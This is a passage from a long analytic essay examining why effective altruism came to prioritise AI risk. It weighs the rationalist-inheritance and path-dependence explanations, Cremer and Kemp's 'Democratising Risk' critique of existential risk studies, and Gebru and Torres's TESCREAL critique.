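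LessWrong has since become much less important as a route into effective altruism. *EA Survey 2022* found that recent joiners were less likely than earlier ones to have first heard of the movement there, though it noted that differences between cohorts can also arise because some people have dropped out. By 2024 the share who had first heard of it there was below 10%.

If the simplest version of the inheritance claim were right, support for AI should have fallen as people from LessWrong became a smaller share of the movement, but it rose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of members who come from LessWrong put AI first, and 20% of other members do. If 40% of members come from LessWrong, 36% of the movement puts AI first. If 10% of members come from LessWrong, only 24% of the movement does.

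Most of today's members must have learned of the case for focusing on AI risk in some other way, though often from people whom the rationalists had already influenced. In 2014 and 2015, only 3% to 5% of respondents had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours. In 2024, almost 16% had first heard of it that way, and 59.2% said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. Another 8.4% had first heard of the movement through Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author became known on LessWrong. If the rationalists did pass the cause on, they did so largely through organisations and friendships that lasted after LessWrong had stopped supplying most of the recruits.

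### Four ways to pass on an idea

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), who worked together at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, studied this process in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday*. In Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed recalled noticing a tightly clustered group at AI events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. When the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving such people large sums in 2022, she wanted to see what effect the money would have.

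Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping circles of effective altruists, longtermists and people concerned with existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They looked at four of the community's activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They chose not to explore parallel communities in depth, such as the researchers who study AI's present-day harms, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed or self-reinforcing than other fields.

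Belonging to an epistemic community is not evidence of being wrong. Political scientists have also used the term for the atmospheric scientists who helped get ozone-destroying chemicals banned.

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums about the future of AI. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. Each step seems to confirm the one before, although the book, the forum posts and the papers may all come from a few dozen people who know one another. But the student has also read a book-length argument and a good deal of debate about it, which is more than most people do before choosing a career.

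Readers vote on LessWrong posts, which can favour whatever the regulars already believe. Its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people who have gained "significant trust" from existing members, and Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify. Career advice can have a stronger effect, because it reaches people about to make a decision. Among people who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, the largest group found it by searching for something like "ethical careers". Someone who searches for a useful job and finds AI at the top of the list may never see a good case for a different list. But an adviser has to give reasons for a ranking, and readers can check them. On the forums, a stranger can attack an argument in public within hours. Transformer, which is mostly critical of the field's isolation, concedes that journals rarely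 match the detail and good faith of the discussions there.

Forecasting turns a vague worry into a number. A 10% chance of catastrophe may look like a measurement even if it is an average of guesses by people who read the same blogs, and other writers may then cite it as independent support. Rao's complaint applies here, since people can argue over whether the figure should be 5% without asking whether anyone knows enough to give one. Yet forecasting also makes it harder for people to fool themselves. Someone who predicts that AI will pass a certain exam by a certain year will turn out to be right or wrong, and others can adjust their trust accordingly. This check works for predictions about AI's progress but works badly for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to confirm that they had come true.

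Publishing a community's ideas as research papers earns them respect from outsiders, whether or not outsiders have checked them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. This was a pilot with one judge, and with only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie also had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, which often lack replications too. Papers can still spread good reasons better than conversation can, because when an experiment uses a public model, even a reader who dislikes effective altruists can rerun it.

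Prize competitions attract people who would otherwise never have written about AI, and entrants have a motive to write what the judges already think. A prize can also reward disagreement, as when Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund offered large sums in 2022 for arguments that would change its estimates about AI. The judges still had to recognise a good objection, and Rao would say that this is the hard part.

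All four practices spread beliefs and reasons together, so describing them can't settle whether people adopted the beliefs because of the reasons or because others held them. Some of what Ahmed told Hendrix suggests that more than arguments drew people in. According to Ahmed, people wearing the movement's merchandise would say, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." This is good evidence that the social life attracts people, but weaker evidence that it changes their beliefs, since these people had joined in and still disagreed with some of the ideas.

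Ahmed also described computer science professors who used FTX money to get out of teaching for a term, and who thought of it as an ordinary grant without looking into the project behind it. Ahmed and colleagues had seen people on the forums suggest not mentioning a project's link with effective altruism. Leaving out the link matters because the same warning from three organisations is more convincing if the organisations seem unrelated. Ahmed didn't say how many such cases there were.

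### Outside the universities

A recent line of criticism holds that the community escaped the checks that academic fields impose on their members. *Whose Safety?* (2026) makes the related complaint that the safety frameworks AI companies publish reflect the community's concern with catastrophe but were designed internally instead of through public deliberation. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports the charge that ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism made the field ideologically uniform and shut out other voices, and adds that the field has broadened in response. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped collaboration across more than 6,000 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own group and that the links between the two groups are fragile.

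An article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, gives the most detailed inside account of this. Researchers and their funders work in the same few buildings in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, and some of them live with and date only each other. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has hired from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. University language researchers complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods. The article also cites a paper that compares research on scheming AI to the ape-language experiments of 50 years ago, in which researchers who badly wanted apes to talk saw language where there was little.

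The people involved have a reasonable defence for not relying on peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed. Peer review in computer science is also poor, and some reviewers use ChatGPT to do it. Universities offered little scrutiny at first, and the early believers could hardly submit to experts who refused to look at the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares their attitude to suspicion of someone who is trying to recruit you to their religion.

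Being shut out is a better excuse for the 2000s than for the 2020s. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places. Nobody had shut these researchers out, and one of their reasons was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, disputes the charge of insularity, arguing that the community has members in many countries, including lawyers, philosophers and people who build AI and would lose money if governments restricted it. The community looks this broad partly because Frazier counts people who have raised similar doubts without ever calling themselves members. Frazier is also describing the community in 2024, after the idea of AI risk had been spreading for over two decades, and it was far smaller when effective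 altruists took up the idea.

If the critics are right, agreement among AI safety researchers is weaker evidence than agreement among that many people would normally be. Isolation can let a belief persist uncorrected, but it doesn't explain why effective altruists, who had their own methods and a successful programme of health charity, would adopt a belief from a neighbouring isolated group.

### The interests that stayed behind

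Early contact with rationalists explains why effective altruists heard about AI risk years before most philanthropists, but it doesn't by itself explain why they made it a major cause. Yudkowsky and others also recommended cryonics, the practice of freezing people just after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. LessWrong's users discussed slowing down ageing, prediction markets, exotic theories of rational choice and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Effective altruists could read about all of these on the same website, from the same admired writers, but none became a major cause.

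Effective altruism's own criteria would explain why it didn't also take up cryonics, another rationalist interest. Suppose that freezing someone costs $30,000 and has a 5% chance of working. The expected cost per life saved is then $600,000, compared with about $4,000 based on the figures Peter Singer gives for GiveWell's donors. To think cryonics could compete with bed nets, someone would have to believe that research could make it vastly cheaper or more reliable. The usual argument for AI risk may have faults, but it concerns a danger to everyone.

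Rationality is a better test, since no cause mattered more to the community. It had its own training organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and ranked ahead of AI among the 2014 respondents. If members had simply absorbed their recruiters' priorities, teaching people to think better should now be one of the movement's top causes. It isn't, while animal welfare has risen, and its rise didn't depend on LessWrong promoting it.

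Ageing fits less neatly. It contributes to most of the world's deaths, and a treatment would help almost everybody, so one might expect it to rate highly on importance. A member could answer that rich people also age and will pay for the research themselves, or that ageing doesn't threaten humanity's survival. Those points are fair, but people can usually find fair objections to a cause that never became popular.

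Effective altruism took up the rationalists' concern about AI but not their interest in cryonics, and the strength of the arguments is only one possible explanation. AI risk had the support of an Oxford institute and a bestselling book, and it offered programmers interesting jobs. Cryonics had a reputation for crankishness and offered young graduates very little to do. A movement concerned with status might therefore have made the same choice as one that weighed the arguments carefully.

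### What a path-dependence explanation needs

The inheritance claim is strongest as a claim about path dependence, in which early and partly accidental events determine where a process ends up. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because manufacturers used it, and manufacturers used it because typists knew it. According to the usual account, a better layout that came later could not replace it.

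To explain AI's rise this way, a historian would have to show that early contact with a different community would have led to a different leading cause. For example, Giving What We Can might have started in a city with a famous institute for preventing nuclear war, and 39% of early members might have come from an arms control forum. Nuclear war also threatens civilisation, and advocates of preventing it could also have argued that the cause was neglected. Contact with the rationalists mattered a great deal if the movement would then have given nuclear security the place AI has today, but it only gave members a head start if they would have turned to AI anyway once the technology improved.

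The explanation also needs a feedback loop strong enough to keep the early lead growing. Forums, career advice and training programmes could supply one, because people who join through them go on to run them. But such a loop would have strengthened whichever cause was ahead, and in 2014 that was poverty. A path-dependence account therefore needs a reason why the loop worked so much better for AI than for poverty, which had more supporters, more money and an established charity evaluator.

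Finally, if lock-in explains the lead, the lead should outlast the reasons for it. AI progress sped up after 2015, so both explanations predict that members' ratings would rise. If progress had stalled and members had kept raising their ratings, that would have been powerful evidence of lock-in.

Comparing members who had different degrees of contact with rationalists could help show whether effective altruism would have taken up AI risk without them. Path dependence would explain the enthusiasm for this cause among LessWrong's members, but so would people joining LessWrong because they were already interested in AI. It would be more telling to follow effective altruists who came in through Singer's books or GiveWell, lived far from Oxford and the Bay Area, and had no rationalist friends. If they came to rate AI risk as highly as everyone else did, but later, then the rationalists affected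 when the movement took up the cause more than whether it did.

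## Cremer and Kemp: an unrepresentative school of thought with wealthy backers

Effective altruists also heard about AI risk from academics. Existential risk studies is a small field whose researchers study how humanity might die out or permanently lose its prospects, and how to prevent that. Two of its main centres were Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In December 2021 a researcher from each, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of Cambridge, attacked the field's foundations in a paper called *Democratising Risk*. They argue that a small group with unusual values and rich supporters built those values into the field's basic concepts, and that the values influence which dangers look most serious. They republished the paper as a book chapter in 2024 with few changes. In a new list of highlights, they put the charge more sharply,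 saying that the field's outlook matches the interests of elites who are themselves adding to existential risk.

If they are right, effective altruists who deferred to these experts about extinction also took on some of the experts' values, perhaps without noticing.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding outlook the techno-utopian approach (TUA). It rests on three beliefs. Transhumanists think there is value in exploring ways of living beyond current human limits, with far longer lives, greater intelligence and more capacity for pleasure, perhaps as digital minds. Total utilitarians think we should maximise the total amount of well-being, so an extra happy life makes the world better no matter who lives it or when. Strong longtermists think effects on the far future are the most important consideration, at least for some decisions.

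These beliefs reinforce one another. If technology allows happier kinds of life, and every happy life counts, then the future could contain far more value than the present. Cremer and Kemp cite one estimate of 10¹⁶ future people even if nobody leaves Earth. People who hold these beliefs therefore see preventing the loss of that future as an overwhelming duty.

Cremer and Kemp describe the TUA as an "ideal type", a simplified model that no single author has to match exactly. They find large parts of it in Bostrom's papers, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. As evidence of its dominance, they note that by May 2021 Bostrom's two best-known papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations, while one of the few papers proposing a different framework had 24. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Bostrom's papers came out in 2002 and 2013 and the other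 paper came out in 2018. Citations are also an imperfect measure of support, since scholars cite work they disagree with.

Some people in the field didn't think the description fit them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Cremer announced the paper, a commenter who had worked on these risks for five or six years wrote that they had never felt drawn to transhumanism or strong longtermism, and saw extinction as the extreme case of ordinary risk research. Another wrote that many longtermists care most about preventing suffering, which puts them at odds with total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp read the best-known authors but didn't survey the rest of the field, so they can't say how many researchers share the outlook.

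### How the values might shape the priorities

Cremer and Kemp start from the claim that few people hold these values. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism. Only some consequentialists are utilitarians, and only some of those are total utilitarians, so the share of philosophers who accept this part of the TUA must be smaller. Most effective altruists, by contrast, are consequentialists.

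The evidence on transhumanism is a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association. Of the 760 members who responded, 90% were male, and their median age was in the early thirties. As Cremer and Kemp admit, this doesn't show how many people outside the association agree with its ideas. Someone who would never join might still welcome a drug that let them live to 150 in good health. Studies of the public's moral views are inconclusive. Whether people think it good to add happy people to the world depends on the context, and their views on extinction match those of experts under some wordings of the question but not others. Still, Cremer and Kemp are probably right that few people hold all three of the beliefs that make up the full outlook.

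Cremer and Kemp also call the field elitist. Most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, many of them at some of the world's most selective universities. Much of its money comes from technology billionaires, some of whom also advise the institutes. They think the TUA echoes the "Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1995 name for Silicon Valley's mixture of free-market economics and faith in inevitable technological progress. The resemblance is real, but Cremer and Kemp don't trace how the ideas would have passed from one group to the other. Donors may also have sought out scholars who already shared their views. The two outlooks also clearly differ on risk, since Silicon Valley's optimists did not usually expect their products to cause human extinction.

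Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for "desirable future development". He explains what is desirable in terms of technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that physics allows. By this definition, a billion years of people living fairly and sustainably without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everybody.

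Ord's definition sounds more neutral. It refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he would leave people to work out what that potential is during a "Long Reflection", once they have made the world safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what it is, and that Ord's own book describes it largely in terms of expansion into space. They accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction, but say that people disagree about futures in which humanity survives.

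Which danger matters most can depend on our values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one danger has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and another has a 10% chance of killing 1 billion, after which humanity recovers. If we count only people alive today, the expected deaths are 80 million and 100 million, so the second danger is slightly more important. If we also count 10¹⁶ future people, the expected loss from extinction is about 10¹⁴ lives, a million times the expected loss from the second danger.

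Cremer and Kemp think this way of ranking dangers favours AI. What scientists know about climate change makes it hard to describe a plausible way for it to kill everyone. They know much less about advanced AI, so nobody can rule out that it could. Cremer and Kemp write that a field that searches for the one hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years but calls the case for it the most speculative of any major risk in his book. Cremer and Kemp would prefer researchers to follow climate science and ask how vulnerable and exposed people are, and how they would respond, as well as how big the hazard is. A moderate volcanic eruption, for example, could cause a catastrophe if it hit critical infrastructure.

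This part of the argument has little force against someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. If the chance of extinction in the example were 10%, the expected deaths among people alive today would be 800 million, and that danger would come first even without counting future people. The TUA therefore makes the most difference to people who think the risk from AI is real but small. Many effective altruists may have thought so in 2015, but fewer do now, which would help explain why their ratings for AI kept rising while their agreement with longtermism slipped.

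Finally, if failing to reach technological maturity is itself a catastrophe, giving up a dangerous technology for good can't be the remedy. Leading authors instead recommend "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing risky ones so the protective ones arrive first. Cremer and Kemp complain that *The Precipice* supports research into safe advanced AI but doesn't recommend delaying or stopping AI. They also object to Bostrom's discussion of constant worldwide surveillance as a defence against inventions that would let a few people destroy civilisation. They want ordinary citizens to debate such proposals in assemblies before governments act on them, and they want scholars to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are best.

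### What the argument leaves open

Cremer and Kemp write that the fact that this school of thought is unrepresentative "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". They object that relying on a single unusual view is risky when people disagree so much about morality and the decisions affect everyone. They also think a more varied field would make fewer mistakes, and cite models by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a uniform group of individually better ones.

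The paper is about existential risk studies and doesn't try to explain why effective altruists chose their causes. It mentions them in passing as a related community, many of whose members think that controlling technology is too hard to be worth attempting. Cremer made the connection more directly in a later Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), which describes the field as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs".

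To explain effective altruism's focus on AI with this paper, someone would need to show that members took their priorities from this field and would have chosen differently if its scholars had held other values. There is good circumstantial evidence that they took ideas from it. MacAskill and Ord, two of the movement's founders, wrote books that Cremer and Kemp criticise, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* persuaded many readers to worry about AI.

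The paper contains evidence against the other claim. Cremer and Kemp object to *The Precipice* partly because they consider developing advanced AI "particularly existentially risky". Both worked in the field, and Cremer described them both as longtermists, though probably not techno-utopian ones, so they are not neutral outsiders. But they reject the TUA as a basis for the field and still think advanced AI could be disastrous. They disagree with Ord about how confident anyone can be and about what to do.

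### Dangerous biology and AI

Cremer and Kemp make their most specific claim about AI in a footnote. They observe that people who study existential risk are often willing to stop or delay dangerous work in biology, such as gain-of-function research, in which scientists may make a virus more infectious or deadly to study it. The same people seldom propose stopping or delaying AI. Cremer and Kemp had not seen a convincing argument that biology is easier to restrict. They suggest that the real reason may be that these people want AI, which, unlike gain-of-function research, is central to the techno-utopian future.

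There was a reasonable case for the first explanation even then. The American government had paused its funding for some gain-of-function experiments from 2014 to 2017, but private companies in several countries pay for most AI research and expect to make a lot of money from it. A commenter on the forum gave much the same reasons for thinking AI hard to stop, and added that experts didn't agree that slowing it down would be good. Another commenter knew many people working on AI safety who would be delighted to learn that stopping was possible. Cremer and Kemp do give an example of successful restraint, the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research, though few companies stood to lose much money from it.

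Since then, prominent people in the field have called for the measures that Cremer and Kemp found missing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, whose funding Cremer and Kemp list, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded in *Time* magazine that six months was far too short, and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same year, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. Cremer and Kemp kept the footnote in their 2024 version and didn't discuss the 2023 letter.

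Yudkowsky is a particularly difficult case for the explanation from desire, because few people have wanted a transhumanist future more, or for longer. The explanation also fits poorly with the timing of the open letter, which appeared four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hopes for the distant future had not changed in those months, but politicians and the public had started to pay attention, so a pause looked less impossible, and the danger had come to seem closer.

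A weaker form of the explanation could still be true. The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement both allow for advanced AI later, and a temporary halt would take away very little of the future a techno-utopian wants. Bostrom made this point in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, so the delay is worth accepting if it cuts the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. Wanting a posthuman future is a reason to oppose a permanent ban, but it can't easily explain opposition to a pause.

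Many people in the field still don't support a pause, and some of them work for the companies that would have to stop. Their jobs may be at least as good an explanation as their hopes for posthuman life. One forum commenter said that by 2021 people in the community had regularly proposed stopping or regulating AI, and another asked whether any of those proposals were public. Cremer and Kemp may have been right about the famous books but underestimated what researchers said to each other in private.

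### Pressure before publication

Cremer described the paper's development in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), the forum post that announced it. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, and the authors had chosen about half of them because they were likely to disagree. Cremer wrote that the two authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of the dispute over whether to publish.

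According to Cremer, some reviewers said that the TUA did not exist, or was not dominant, and then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders who held that view. Senior scholars said in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said that she and Kemp did not know whether these fears were justified. She added that many other effective altruists had engaged with the arguments and improved them, but that the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly a reviewer identified with the movement. She based that impression on about 20 people, most of whose comments nobody else has seen.

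Funders and prominent members quickly replied that the fears were unfounded. MacAskill said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to fund serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants across the movement, said it was interested in doing the same. Another commenter said that whoever had issued the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

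One commenter found it hard to believe that anybody had advised against publication for the sake of funding. After a private call with Cremer, the commenter accepted that some people with a track record in the field had done so, but thought the pressure came from circumstances that didn't apply across the whole movement. Someone else reported hearing similar warnings several times from different people. Another researcher had published critiques of organisations funded by Open Philanthropy while working at one, and had not found this a problem.

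Both accounts can be true. Funders may be entirely willing to pay their critics, while researchers, who need the income and can't be sure of that willingness, keep quiet anyway. Papers and forums would then show more agreement than there really is, and a newcomer would hear fewer objections to the usual priorities than actually exist. This might help sustain a belief, but it is weaker evidence about how effective altruists first came to believe in AI risk, because there was little money in the subject before 2015.

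### The replies on the forum

The post drew more than 300 comments. Several people thought the paper tried to cover too much and asserted things it should have argued for. One critic was surprised that a paper with so many reviewers didn't properly explain the case for differential technological development. Cremer answered that she and Kemp had set out to list unanswered questions, as a research agenda would, and took no position on many of them. She thought that requiring them to address every possible counterargument held them to a standard nobody applied to the field's most famous works.

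Other commenters complained that the paper was unfair to Bostrom, who recommends mass surveillance only if a certain hypothesis about dangerous technology is true, and who discusses at length how a tyrant could abuse it. Cremer replied that how readers understand the idea matters more than what Bostrom privately intends. Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted it in a TED talk. Cremer's worry about how politicians might use the idea is fair, but it doesn't justify leaving out his qualifications.

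One commenter made a more basic reply, questioning whether a field needs to be representative at all. The commenter argued that people with different values can all do better by concentrating on what they care about most. Total utilitarians and strong longtermists care about extinction far more than almost anyone else, so it makes sense for them to be over-represented among the few people who study it. People with other values already have more influence nearly everywhere else, and lose little by leaving this small area to those who care most about it.

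Someone objected that this works only while the specialists' decisions have little effect on everyone else, which would not be true of worldwide surveillance. The commenter answered that scholars can't impose such a policy, because democratic governments consult many other groups first. Cremer and Kemp had anticipated this exchange, pointing out that the UN Secretary-General had referred to existential risks in a major report, that Boris Johnson had mentioned Ord's work while he was prime minister, and that a think tank was passing the field's advice to the British government. These examples show that the scholars had access to politicians, but not that politicians followed their advice.

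Defending the field as a specialisation also means conceding much of what Cremer and Kemp say about it. If the field has many longtermists because they care most about its subject, then its conclusions depend partly on self-selection. That may be harmless in a small academic speciality, but effective altruists can't use the same defence because they claim to compare all causes impartially. Cancer researchers can study cancer without showing that it is more important than malaria, but anyone who tells donors which problem to fund next has to justify that ranking.

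Commenters also argued that majorities have often been wrong about morality, citing slavery and the treatment of women. Others said that a vote among people alive today would ignore future generations, who have more at stake than anyone. Cremer and Kemp had explicitly said that an unpopular view can be true, so these arguments would work better against a critic who thought otherwise. One reply took a middle position that seems sensible. It said that a small group that disagrees with most of humanity should find out how similar groups have gone wrong and check whether it is making the same mistakes.

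### Cremer's later statements

Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and the movement lost one of its largest donors. Cremer had already drawn up a list of reforms, with comments from Kemp, and discussed them with MacAskill. The reforms included protecting whistleblowers, being more open about who makes decisions, and spreading control of funding among more people. She wrote on the forum, as CarlaZoeC, that MacAskill had been too busy to take them further and had promised to pass them to his team, but that she never heard from the team. She described the reforms as standard precautions that would have lowered the risk of the FTX disaster, though she didn't claim they would certainly have prevented it.

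By then Cremer no longer considered herself an effective altruist. She argued that outsiders had a right to ask who influenced the movement's funding, and why, because its members claimed to analyse risks on behalf of all humanity. She said effective altruists had been kind to her since the paper came out.

Cremer also had to explain the role of Émile Torres, a philosopher who had become one of longtermism's fiercest critics. Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft together, and Cremer joined them in December 2020. Some forum users thought the authors should have disclosed this, and suspected that it explained the hostile reviews. Cremer replied that the reviewers described in the post had not known about Torres's involvement, and that the final paper was an entirely different work that cited Torres wherever it drew on Torres's arguments. The three had stopped working together partly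 because Cremer hoped to start a debate inside effective altruism, whereas Torres wanted to warn everyone else against it.

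## The TESCREAL critique: a shared ideological ancestry

Torres also made that warning with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm AI systems already do. They wanted to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task. They traced the ambition to seven related ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL. Torres introduced the term to general readers in 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The academic version, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, came out in April 2024 in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, which also included the study of AI safety by Ahmed and colleagues.

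Gebru and Torres write mainly about the people who build AI, but their thesis also implies an explanation of effective altruism's priorities. On this account, effective altruists care so much about AI because they inherited a view of the future in which everything depends on it.

### Seven ideologies

The dates below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper.

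| Ideology | Beginnings | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Word popularised in 1957; movement from the late 1980s | People should use technology to become cleverer, healthier and longer-lived, until they are "posthuman" |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, through technology and free markets |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will soon change the world faster than people can understand |
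| Cosmism (modern) | 2010 | Posthumans and digital minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is one of the most important things to reason about |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | Effects on the far future are a key moral priority |

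Several of the seven TESCREAL ideologies overlap. Torres calls extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variations of transhumanism, and admits that extropianism is mostly defunct. Ozy Brennan's 2024 reply in the magazine Asterisk, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, treats cosmism as a near-synonym of extropianism. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, so the list reduces to transhumanism in several forms, rationalism, and effective altruism.

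Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists Gebru and Torres's reasons for grouping these ideologies together. The ideologies share roots in eugenics, their communities overlap, and their followers expect technology to bring either paradise or doom. Gebru and Torres also think that the prejudices of the early eugenicists are widespread in these communities, and that a group of current and former billionaires has given the communities enormous influence.

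### How the bundle would lead to AI

The central hope of the TESCREAL bundle is that people will overcome disease and death, redesign themselves and settle the universe. AGI could invent most of the technology this requires. Torres compares it to a god that atheists decide to build because they don't believe in the existing one. The same power would make AGI dangerous if it turned on its makers, so the people who expect the most from it also have the most to fear. Someone who thinks of AI as merely a useful technology doesn't have this reason to be preoccupied with it.

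Longtermism raises the stakes of AI risk by counting potential future people, the kind of arithmetic Matthews objected to in 2015. Torres compares Bostrom's estimate of at least 10⁵⁸ future digital people with the 1.3 billion people who live in poverty today. Torres sees the same reasoning in Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war to stop AGI. When asked how many people could die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that enough should survive to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

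Torres's account in Truthdig of how effective altruists reached this point is surprisingly close to one a defender might give. Torres writes that in the early 2010s some of them realised that humanity could last another billion years on Earth and far longer in space, and worked out what that meant for anyone trying to help as many people as possible. On this account, they were led there by an argument. A shared ancestry would help explain why the argument's premises seemed natural to them. People who had spent years discussing uploaded minds might not stop to ask whether a simulated person counts, or whether anyone could make one. If the same calculation had reached a movement of aid workers, many might have objected to its first step.

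### Present harms

Gebru and Torres think this vision is already hurting people. Unlike a system designed for one job, a system that is supposed to do everything can't be tested, because nobody can say what it should and shouldn't be used for. Globaia gives the example of Meta's model Galactica, which the company advertised as able to summarise papers and solve maths problems. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Large models also use a lot of energy and depend on badly paid work. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters.

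According to Gebru and Torres, talk of extinction helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm their products cause. A company that says it is protecting humanity from dangerous AI can call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products. They also quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When someone asked him about present harms such as biometric surveillance, he answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

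Tegmark's remark is good evidence of how one prominent person ranks the problems, but it doesn't show that worrying about extinction leaves less attention for the others. To show that, a researcher would have to find funding, laws or news coverage that addressed extinction risk and would otherwise have addressed present harms. Most of the harms in the paper come from companies building AI quickly, which many people worried about extinction also want to stop. Inside effective altruism, AI safety competes for money more with malaria prevention and farm animal welfare than with research on surveillance, which was never one of the movement's main causes.

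### Descent from eugenics

Three claims in this critique are easily confused: that the ideologies descend from eugenics, that the same people belong to several of them, and that their members share a set of beliefs today. Any of these could be true without the others.

A claim of historical descent needs evidence that later thinkers took their ideas from earlier ones, and Gebru and Torres have quite a lot of it for transhumanism. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by encouraging "fit" people to have children and preventing others from having them. California sterilised people under such a programme until 1979. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics from the 1990s, after genetic engineering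 had made it conceivable to alter people within a generation. Its supporters say that enhancement people choose for themselves has nothing to do with the old prejudices, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

Some of their evidence for that doubt comes from the Extropians' mailing list, where leading figures ranked races by intelligence in 1996. Bostrom sent the list a racist email and apologised for it after Torres found it in 2023, though Torres thought the apology inadequate. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom also listed "dysgenic pressures" as an existential risk, meaning the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until humanity becomes less capable. *TESCREAL*, Torres's later overview of the thesis, adds 19th-century Russian Cosmism to the movement's roots.

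The line of descent to effective altruism is much harder to trace. Torres suggests that the movement could be seen as what happened when rationalists turned to ethics. But GiveWell and Giving What We Can began with poverty, and many early members had come to the subject through Peter Singer. Rationalists were important neighbours and recruits, as the 2014 survey showed, but the movement had other origins too. Any large movement has many, and a historian who starts from eugenics and follows one line forward will find eugenics at the root. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their talk of techno-millenarianism to Christian and political debates of the early and mid-20th century. That ancestry probably has as little bearing on whether Gebru and Torres are right as Huxley's career has on AI.

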